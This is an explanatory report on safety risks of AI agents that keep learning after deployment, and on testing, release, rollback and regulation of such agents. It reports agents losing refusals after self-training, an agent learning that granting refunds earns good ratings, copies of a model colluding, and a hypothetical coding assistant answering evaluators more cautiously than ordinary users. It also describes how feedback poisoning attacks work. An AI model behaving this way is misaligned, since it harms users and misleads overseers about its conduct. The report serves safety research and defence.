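*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) measured how self-training affects safety by comparing models before and after Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model invents coding problems and then solves them. A program runs the code to check the answers, so the model needs no outside data. The table gives the percentage of safe answers on two sets of harmful requests, and the percentage of requests for malicious code that the models refused.

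| Model | HarmBench | SALAD-Bench | Malicious code refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 64.0 → 59.5 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Base | 64.8 → 57.0 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Every score fell. Shao and colleagues also repeated the training on the two 7-billion-parameter models and tested them every ten steps. The share of safe answers declined gradually over 200 steps. Refusals to write malicious code fell the most, probably because the training rewarded working code and a request for malicious code resembles any other coding task.

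These models are not the best test of lost safety training. Two are base models, which developers release before most safety training, and all four gave unsafe answers to roughly a third of the HarmBench requests from the start.

SEAgent, which is closer to a real product, operates a computer through the screen and practises on tasks chosen to address its recent failures. After this training, it completed an unsafe action in 55.3% of risky test tasks, up from 39.5%. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on tasks involving phishing websites, but fell on tasks involving reCAPTCHA checks. In one example, a user asked the agent to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers. The original agent refused, but the retrained one made the edit.

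### Tests of repeated updates in 2026

Whether training weakens refusals depends partly on what users send. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, used the voting method of Zuo and colleagues to update five small chat models on incoming prompts. They measured the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful test requests that produce a harmful answer.

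When the prompts were all mathematics problems, the rate hardly changed in most tests, though it fell by 30 points in one. When the experimenters then added 50 harmless general instructions, the rate rose in all five models, by 2 to 16 points. The largest rise was from 4% to 20%. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the votes rewarded following instructions, and that this carried over to harmful instructions.

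When harmful requests were added to the training, models that already refused most of them usually refused even more often, because refusals tend to end in the same few words and so win the vote. But one model's compliance with a particular set of harmful requests rose from 82% to 94%. In both cases, the models improved less in mathematics than they did without the harmful requests.

The mathematics result seems to conflict with the decline under Absolute-Zero. The two experiments used different tasks, models and rewards, so they don't show which difference explains the results. Khattar and colleagues trained their models without a penalty on drift, so such a penalty can't explain why those models stayed stable.

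An agent with frozen weights can still become less safe if it keeps a memory. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models records of harmless web and household tasks. Attacks then succeeded more often against every model on all three safety tests. On one web test, the success rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the agents added to their memories as they worked, the rate rose early and never returned to its starting level.

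In a control experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced the records with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was 38% with these instructions and 51% with the records, so the difference came from the records' content rather than the prompt's length. The records showed the agent how to complete tasks but contained almost nothing about when to decline them.

Part of the measured decline in safety is a gain in competence. In some cases, the memory mainly helped the agent format an action correctly, which let it finish a harmful task it had previously failed. This explained up to 17% of the newly unsafe responses on the web test and up to 39% on the household test. Tests of retrained weights have the same weakness, because an agent that tries to do something dangerous and fails may count as safe.

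A change stored in an agent's memory can also be sudden. In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it was treating refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and its safety score fell sharply.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The studies above mostly concern an agent that becomes too willing to act. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow field makes a model behave badly in unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues found this in models trained on insecure code, and later work found it with other narrow sets of harmful examples.

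Those researchers chose the bad examples on purpose, but a deployed agent could collect similar ones by accident. If programmers keep code without noticing its security flaws, a reward based on kept edits will train the agent to write more code like it. Whether this would change the agent's behavior on other tasks probably depends on how much of the data is bad and what else the training includes.

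### Could an agent's goals change?

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, considers the larger possibility that learning after release could change what an agent tries to achieve. The main post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways this could happen.

The developer may lose control over how the agent generalises. Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward bad conduct, but after release the tasks come from the agent's job. The post compares this with people who become less honest about their time when paid by the hour, or more manipulative when they work in sales. It also cites the OpenClaw-RL experiment, in which an agent learned to help a simulated student hand in homework without obvious signs of AI writing.

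In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran a small test of whether incentives a model meets in use can override its earlier training. They trained a model to use a coding tool on mathematics problems, then gave it easy problems on which skipping the tool earned a higher reward. After five rounds, its tool use on hard problems had fallen from 57% to 17%, and its accuracy on them from 59% to 45%. The model's weights stayed fixed, and only the history in its context changed. The experiment shows how quickly experience can outweigh training, although skipping a tool isn't dangerous in itself.

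The agent might also revise its aims by thinking about them. The post uses Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for coming to see one's existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, as when a person moves from common-sense morality to utilitarianism. An agent trained to be helpful, honest and harmless might meet a case where these conflict, and settle it by ranking one above the others. It might also revise its aims when human wishes are unclear, or when it changes its view of something its values depend on, such as whether consciousness exists. Some developers encourage reflection. Anthropic, for example, writes in the constitution for its model Claude that it hopes Claude will endorse its values after careful thought. An agent without memory loses its conclusions when the session ends, but one that keeps learning could store them.

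An agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. The post's answer to this objection is that planning already involves questioning subgoals, so the agent will have the habit. That makes reflection on deeper goals possible, but it doesn't show that the agent would question them too, which even the post describes as less obvious.

Finally, goals might spread between copies of an agent that share memories or weight updates. The post cites Alex Mallen's argument that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread, because it gives an agent a motive to pass it on. Han and colleagues observed a simpler kind of spread among eight copies of a model playing a game in which collusion was beneficial only if enough copies took part. When four colluders were needed, earlier training against collusion had cut the rate from 77% to 57% with DPO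 and to 36% with GRPO, but it rose again over the following rounds, in which the copies could see one another's choices and rewards. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged collusion.

| Possible cause | Observed | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation outside the developer's control | Harmless training can weaken refusals, and narrow bad examples can have broad effects | Ordinary work gives an agent lasting harmful goals |
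| Reflection | Developers ask models to reflect on their values | Reflection changes an agent's main goals, and the agent stores the result |
| Spread between copies | Agents copy profitable conduct from a shared history | Goals spread through shared memories or weights |

The post's other main argument is more certain. Safety training and testing currently come last, so they apply to the model that people use. If the agent keeps learning after release, earlier tests describe it less well, and removing dangerous information from the original training data protects less because the agent can learn it later.

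These risks are greatest when updates can move the agent arbitrarily far from its tested version and nobody can read what it has learned. According to the post, companies are somewhat unlikely to release such agents to the public, but the agents will probably appear as open models and perhaps inside the companies. A loop like Cursor's, which produces separate checkpoints, can repeat safety training at the end of every cycle.

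### The case for updating

Behdin and colleagues argue that frozen policies also become unsafe. They give the example of an industrial robot that repeats one movement. It seems to need no further learning, but its joints wear and its accuracy drifts. Safety rules also change, and an agent that keeps learning might adapt to a new one without its developer training a new model from scratch. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* similarly argues that a developer who sees an agent misbehave in an unfamiliar situation could quickly train it to do better, which may work more reliably than adding another line to its instructions.

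In the CLaaS experiment, training on live attacks made the model much harder to attack successfully. But the reward measured whether the model followed its rules, so the result supports updates designed to improve safety and provides little evidence about updates that reward only finished work. A developer can also freeze an agent between deliberate repairs, which avoids some of the drift but leaves known faults in place for longer.

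### Poisoned feedback

Someone could also deliberately change an agent's behaviour by adding bad data to its training, which researchers call poisoning. If the agent learns from user ratings, anyone with an account can add data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) studied an attacker who could only write prompts and rate the replies. The attacker could still make a 7-billion-parameter model repeat false claims and favour insecure code. The model's general abilities hardly changed, so ordinary capability tests would have missed the attack.

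In one of those experiments, the attacker supplied 10% of 2,000 training examples. No single user could supply a tenth of the feedback for a popular product, but the number of bad examples may matter more than their share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the number of bad documents needed stayed nearly the same as the datasets grew. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. Two hundred bad examples make up 10% of 2,000 examples but only 0.1% of 200,000, so if the number decides the outcome, collecting more honest feedback gives little protection.

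Results vary on how much poisoned data an attack needs. *SAFER* (2025) reports an earlier finding that poisoning 0.5% of the preference data could plant hidden harmful behaviour in a model trained with DPO. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o mini learned a moderate amount of hidden behaviour from 2% bad data, while most of the GPT models tested did not learn it. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which misleading the training may take many added preferences. The attacker's aim probably explains some of the difference. Honest data seldom covers the rare situation that triggers a hidden behaviour, so it does little to correct that behaviour, whereas poisoned data meant to change everyday answers has to outweigh many honest examples.

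Bad data can also come from sources other than users. A judge model may read web pages, documents or tool outputs that an outsider wrote. Another agent can add to a shared memory, and an employee or contractor may have access to the logs. Data can also be corrupted without an attacker. Behdin and colleagues mention a worn sensor whose false readings corrupt the learning signal.

The type of reward affects how vulnerable the agent is to attack. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that GRPO with rewards computed by a fixed rule uses no external preference labels that an attacker could corrupt. The result of a test suite, for example, does not depend on users' opinions. But users can still influence training through the tasks they choose. Khattar and colleagues found that specially designed prompts could make self-voting models more harmful, and that a simple filter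 failed to stop them.

### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples in each update | Rewards good conduct that everyday tasks leave out | The agent may start refusing harmless requests |
| A limit on drift | Keeps the policy close to a trusted checkpoint | Slows learning and can miss changes on rare requests |
| Filtered data | Removes harmful or suspicious examples | Harmless examples can also weaken refusals |
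| Stronger character training | Aims to give the model values that later training changes less | Little direct evidence under repeated updates |

Safety examples supply a signal that task rewards lack. Self-training reduced one Absolute-Zero model's HarmBench score from 64.0% to 59.5%. Shao and colleagues then gave the model a short course of safety training, which raised the score to 62.75%, recovering about 70% of the loss. Zhao and colleagues similarly added records of refusals to their agents' memory. The agents behaved less dangerously but also refused more harmless requests. Safety examples probably work better when the reward ignores safety than when it favours bad conduct, since they had little effect in the therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues.

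A limit on drift protects safety training only if the developer measures drift on dangerous requests. In the earlier example, where refusals of such requests fell from 95% to 73%, the KL divergence from the original policy is 0.17 on dangerous requests but only 0.05 on harmless ones. A developer who checked only everyday traffic would measure less than a third of the drift on dangerous requests. More targeted methods remove the part of an update that conflicts with safety, or restrict an adapter to changes that should not affect safety. *SafeAnchor* notes that existing methods of this kind deal with a single round of fine-tuning. Small losses can build up over many rounds. If each update preserved 99% of an agent's remaining refusals, about 61% would be left after 50 updates, which an agent that updates every five hours would reach in less than eleven days.

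Filtering is most useful against poisoning and obviously harmful content. It would have done little in the experiments where every example was harmless. Text that looks innocent can still produce a damaging update, so *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) selects examples by how they would change the weights. If the agent stores what it learns as text, the developer can filter those lessons as well as the material it learned from.

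Character training tries to give a model stable traits and values instead of a list of things to refuse. Subramani and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about it and suggest adding a little of it to each daily update. The most closely related evidence is mixed. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* cites reasonable success in preventing misalignment by controlling how a model generalises during fine-tuning. In the tool-use experiment by Han and colleagues, however, the specially trained models started out more accurate than the original model on hard problems but ended up less accurate. That training taught one narrow habit, so the result may not carry over to broader values, but it shows that good conduct at release may not last.

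## Testing, releasing and withdrawing an updated policy

No defence against drift is reliable enough for a developer to release updates untested. A developer who freezes a model can test it thoroughly once, but a loop like Composer's, which produces a new checkpoint about every five hours, needs a release procedure that is fast enough to repeat and still catches serious faults.

### Why a safety evaluation goes out of date

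The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an invented coding assistant, CodeBot, to show how learning after release can make safety evaluations out of date. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. These results hold until the next version if CodeBot's weights stay fixed, but if the weights change with users' reactions, people will be using a different model after six months that nobody has evaluated.

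CodeBot could change in several ways without an attack:

- It learns about exploits from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons, so it becomes more capable than the evaluators found.
- Many users who argue with a refusal have a good reason for their request. Training on their satisfaction makes CodeBot refuse less often, including when the reason is bad.
- It learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask, and answers them more cautiously than ordinary requests.

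More frequent testing would reveal the new knowledge and the missing refusals, but it wouldn't help if CodeBot behaved differently during tests.

The argument is weaker for a loop like Cursor's, which tests each fixed checkpoint before release. The difficulty there is the time and cost of testing so many versions.

In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2025) argues that current evaluation methods are too expensive to repeat continually. A major release usually comes with a model card, which reports benchmark results and the findings of red teams, people who try to make the model misbehave. Experts can't repeat this work every five hours. Chan also considers a case in which every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day.

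Reusing the same tests also makes them less informative, because the model may adapt to them even if the test questions never enter the training data. For example, if a developer rejects every checkpoint that fails a particular set of 200 questions, the remaining checkpoints will tend to be good at those questions.

Chan suggests two less demanding methods that might still work. One is to check outputs during use with classifiers. Chan later added that probes, which read a model's internal activity, perform about as well as language-model classifiers with a fraction of the compute. The other method is metamorphic testing, which checks that an irrelevant change to the input leaves the output unchanged. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, and a developer can test this even after the laws change. Chan notes that researchers had not yet applied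 either method to continual learning, and doubts that they would be enough.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes setting limits on how far a model may drift from its evaluated version and re-evaluating it whenever it exceeds them. A developer could then run quick tests on every checkpoint and save the full evaluation for larger changes. Small changes can still matter, so the developer should also repeat the full evaluation at fixed intervals.

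### Tests before anyone uses the checkpoint

Regression tests come first because they take few resources to run. They use a fixed set of tasks to check whether a new version has become worse at something the agent could already do. Microsoft's *Build regression testing pipelines to detect agent drift* recommends comparing every new version with a fixed baseline.

Safety tests come next, but a clean result says little about rare failures. If a model fails with probability q, the chance that it gives n safe answers in a row is

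(1 − q)^n.

A model that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of giving 300 safe answers in a row. To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 30,000 safe answers in a row, even though the checkpoint will be out of date in five hours.

The next step is shadow running, in which the new checkpoint receives copies of real requests but users see only the current version's answers. This can reveal crashes, slow responses and sudden changes in how often the model refuses or calls a tool. The developer must block the shadow agent's actions or send them to a sandbox, since otherwise both versions might act on the same request and, for example, refund a customer twice.

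Shadow running works best when the agent produces a single output, such as an autocomplete suggestion. In a longer task, the shadow agent may ask the customer a question that the live agent never asked, and nobody will answer it. Users also never see the shadow agent's work, so the developer can't learn whether they would have liked it.

### Release to a small share of users

The developer then lets a few people use the new version. Engineers call this a canary release. Microsoft's *Implement progressive deployment strategies* suggests starting with 5% of traffic and watching the results for 24 hours. If they are acceptable, the developer raises the share to 25%, 50% and then 100% over several days. If scores fall too far below the baseline, the system automatically restores the old version. In Microsoft's example, a code-review agent fails if it misses 15% more security vulnerabilities than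 the current version.

This schedule doesn't fit a five-hour loop, which would produce four newer checkpoints before the first 24 hours were over. The developer has to either release less often or shorten the trial.

A small release also reveals only large faults. Suppose a service has 10,000 sessions a day and 30% of them succeed. A 5% release lasting one day covers 500 sessions, which is enough to reliably detect a fall in the success rate to about 24%, but not to 29%.

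### How much data an A/B comparison needs

An A/B test can measure smaller differences if its groups are large. The number of sessions needed in each group, or arm, is roughly

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²,

where p is the success rate and d is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

As an illustration, suppose an update raises the success rate from 30.0% to 30.3%. The test needs

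16 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.003² ≈ 370,000 sessions per arm.

A service with 10,000 sessions a day would take about 75 days to collect the required sessions. In that time, a loop that produces a checkpoint every five hours would produce about 360. Very large products can collect the sessions much faster. The formula assumes that sessions are independent, but sessions from the same person are not, so a real test may need more.

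Frequent testing also produces false passes. In a second illustration, a developer tests a new checkpoint every five hours, or about 33 a week. Suppose that none of them is an improvement, and that the test wrongly passes 5% of such worthless updates. On average,

33 × 0.05 ≈ 1.7

updates will pass each week, so the developer will usually release one or two that do nothing useful. Over a year, this adds up to about 87 apparent improvements. If the developer passed only 0.15% of worthless updates, the chance of any false pass in a week would be about 5%, but each test would need more than twice as many sessions.

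Cursor's rule is to release a checkpoint unless the tests show a significant regression. This rule will usually let through updates that make no difference, so the more serious error is missing a small loss. If each of 33 updates over a week lowered a 30% success rate by 0.1 percentage points, detecting any one of these drops would take about 3.4 million sessions per arm. By the end of the week the rate would be 26.7%, and detecting the difference from the original checkpoint would take only about 3,100 sessions per arm. A developer who updates often should therefore keep a small group of users on an older version for comparison.

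### Lyft's self-updating matching system

An A/B test also assumes that the version one person gets doesn't affect anyone else's results. This assumption fails for a ride-hailing service, where all the riders in a city share the same drivers. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lyft tested a matching system that has learned in real time since 2021.

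Every few seconds, the software pairs waiting riders with available drivers. The learned part is V(s), an estimate of what a driver at a particular place and time will earn over the next few hours. After the system matches a driver at s to a trip ending at s′, it makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γ^d V(s′) − V(s)),

where r is the fare, d is the length of the trip, γ makes later earnings count for less, and α is the step size. Suppose that V is $225 in Oakland at 7 am, and a driver gets a $45 trip to a place where V is $200. Ignoring the discount, the trip is worth $20 more than expected. With α = 0.1, the Oakland estimate rises to $227. The system favours trips that are worth more than expected, so it tends to send drivers where they will soon be needed.

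Lyft limited what the learning could change. The learned values only score possible matches, and a separate program chooses among them under fixed rules, such as one rider per driver. Lyft also calculated V from simple factors, such as location, time and vehicle type. Azagirre and colleagues considered neural networks too opaque for such a critical system.

Lyft tested its new system with "switchback" experiments, in which everyone in a region used the same system at any given time. Giving the new system to only half of the riders would have moved drivers around the city and changed the service for the other half too. Lyft randomly assigned the old or new system to a block of time, used the other one in the next block, and reversed the order the following week. It also discarded data from around each switch. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after the new system came on, so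 a fair test needed blocks of more than four hours. Longer blocks meant fewer comparisons each week, so the experiment took longer.

With the new system, the share of requests for which Lyft could not find a driver fell by 13%. Rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimated that the change would add more than $30 million a year in revenue, and introduced the system everywhere in late 2021.

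The service improvements are good evidence that the new system worked better than the old one. The revenue figure is less certain because it comes from Lyft's internal models. The experiment also doesn't isolate the benefit of continual learning, because the new system, unlike the old one, took future earnings into account. A system that considered future earnings but updated its estimates only once a week might have achieved part of the gain.

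Azagirre and colleagues write that "it is hard to trust an algorithm that can change itself", and see this as one reason such systems are rare in critical operations. Lyft used its tests to compare two matching methods, not to approve each new set of values. This is more acceptable for a table of expected earnings than for a language model, where an update can change almost any behaviour.

### Monitoring, and scoring tasks before learning from them

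After a full release, the developer has to keep measuring performance without relying only on the fixed tests. New requests provide fresh test questions if the developer follows a strict order:

1. The agent attempts a task with its current weights.
2. The developer records the score.
3. Only then can the task enter the training data.

Statisticians call this prequential evaluation. If s_t(θ) is the score of weights θ on task t, the agent's average over T tasks is

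(1/T) Σ s_t(θ_(t−1)), summed over t = 1 to T,

where θ_(t−1) are the weights before the agent learns from task t. Mirtaheri and colleagues scored their agents in this order. If the agent trained on a task first, a high score might show only that it had memorised the answer.

A learning agent's average score changes when the tasks become easier or harder. To separate this effect from learning, the developer can run a frozen copy of the original model on a sample of the same tasks. Suppose the agent scores 62% one week and 55% the next, while the frozen copy scores 60% and then 50%. The tasks probably became harder, because the frozen copy's score fell too, and the agent's lead over it grew from two percentage points to five.

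This method can't replace safety tests, because live tasks rarely include dangerous requests. At least some scores must also come from a source other than the user reactions the agent trains on.

### What an earlier checkpoint can't restore

If monitoring reveals a fault, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This is quick if the developer has kept everything that shaped the old version's behaviour, including its weights, system prompt and tools. The developer should also pause training and find the data or reward that caused the fault, or the next update may bring it back.

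Choosing a checkpoint to restore is harder when a fault has developed gradually, because there may be no clear last good version. Logs of the data used in each update help narrow the search. Restoring a much older checkpoint also undoes any repairs made since.

Restoring the weights leaves many effects of the faulty version in place:

- Emails it sent, payments it made and files it deleted without a backup.
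- Private information it revealed.
- False beliefs it gave people, and users who left because of it.
- Notes it wrote in the agent's memory, which the restored model will read.
- Records of its behaviour, which may enter later training data or another company's model.

Behdin and colleagues express this limit formally. In their model, what happens next depends on the whole history of the agent's actions and observations, and the agent can't return to an earlier history. A developer can restore θ, but the old policy then acts in a world that the faulty one has changed. At Lyft, drivers would still be wherever the previous system had sent them. The market would probably need time to settle after the switch back, as it did after the switch to the new system.

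Some of this damage is repairable if the developer prepares for it. If the agent saves a copy of a file before editing it, the developer can restore the original, and if it holds outgoing payments for an hour, there is time to cancel a mistaken one.

### Microsoft Foundry's improvement loop

In November 2026, Microsoft described a loop that automates much of this procedure for agents built on Foundry, its platform for business software. The loop mainly searches for better instructions, skills, tool descriptions and underlying models. Replacing the model changes the agent's policy, but most of the loop's changes are to the context. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) reports that the optimiser and the training options are still in preview.

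The loop starts on a schedule or after an alert and works as follows:

1. The system scores live work for quality, tool use, speed and cost.
2. If quality has dropped, the team looks for other causes, such as a broken tool, a new kind of request or a change in the grader.
3. The system samples varied conversations, and people check the labels that say what the right outcome was.
4. The optimiser generates possible changes, tests them and ranks the results.
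5. An engineer reviews the selected change.
6. The change must pass regression tests on tasks that the optimiser did not use.
7. After release, the new version becomes the baseline for the next round.

The check for other causes is useful for weight updates too. If someone changes the grader's instructions, an agent's score can fall even though its behaviour hasn't changed, and retraining it would be a mistake.

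The engineer's review is harder to apply to weight updates, because nobody can read changed weights the way they can read a revised instruction. The last step changes the baseline after every release, so a team still needs an older version for comparison.

The cost that Chan describes remains when the search is automated. Evaluation accounts for most of the cost of a run, according to the abstract of *Agents That Improve Over Time* (QCon AI, 2026), a talk about building Foundry's optimiser.

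### Rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act has specific rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants. The rules would usually not cover an ordinary coding assistant.

Article 15 requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. For example, a hiring agent might recommend whom to interview and then learn from which applicants get interviews. It could keep confirming its own bias because it never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. The article also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

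Under Article 43(4), a "substantial modification" to a system normally requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that keeps learning, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider had already determined the change at the time of the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. According to Recital 128, which explains the rule, that assessment must also have covered the change.

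This suits a system like Lyft's, where the provider can say exactly which values will change and how. It is much harder to apply to a language-model agent, because nobody can list everything it might learn. The provider could specify the data, the update method, the release tests and the limits on drift, but the article doesn't say whether that would be enough.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk requirements, including Article 15, to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers. It amended Article 43 but did not change that article's rule on predetermined changes. For most systems already in use when the requirements take effect, they apply only after a significant change in design, so providers of agents that keep learning will need to know whether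 a series of updates counts as such a change. By 2 September 2027, the European Commission must publish guidance on plans for monitoring systems after release.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Congress gave it explicit authority in 2022 to approve a "predetermined change control plan", and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024, which it reissued in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

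- A description of the changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with the results that it must achieve.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The guidance covers both automatic and manual updates, but the plan should describe specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. For a program that detects tumours, the plan could allow retraining on images from a new scanner and set a minimum accuracy for release. A manufacturer would find it very difficult to write such a plan for a medical agent that learned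 whatever its users happened to reward.
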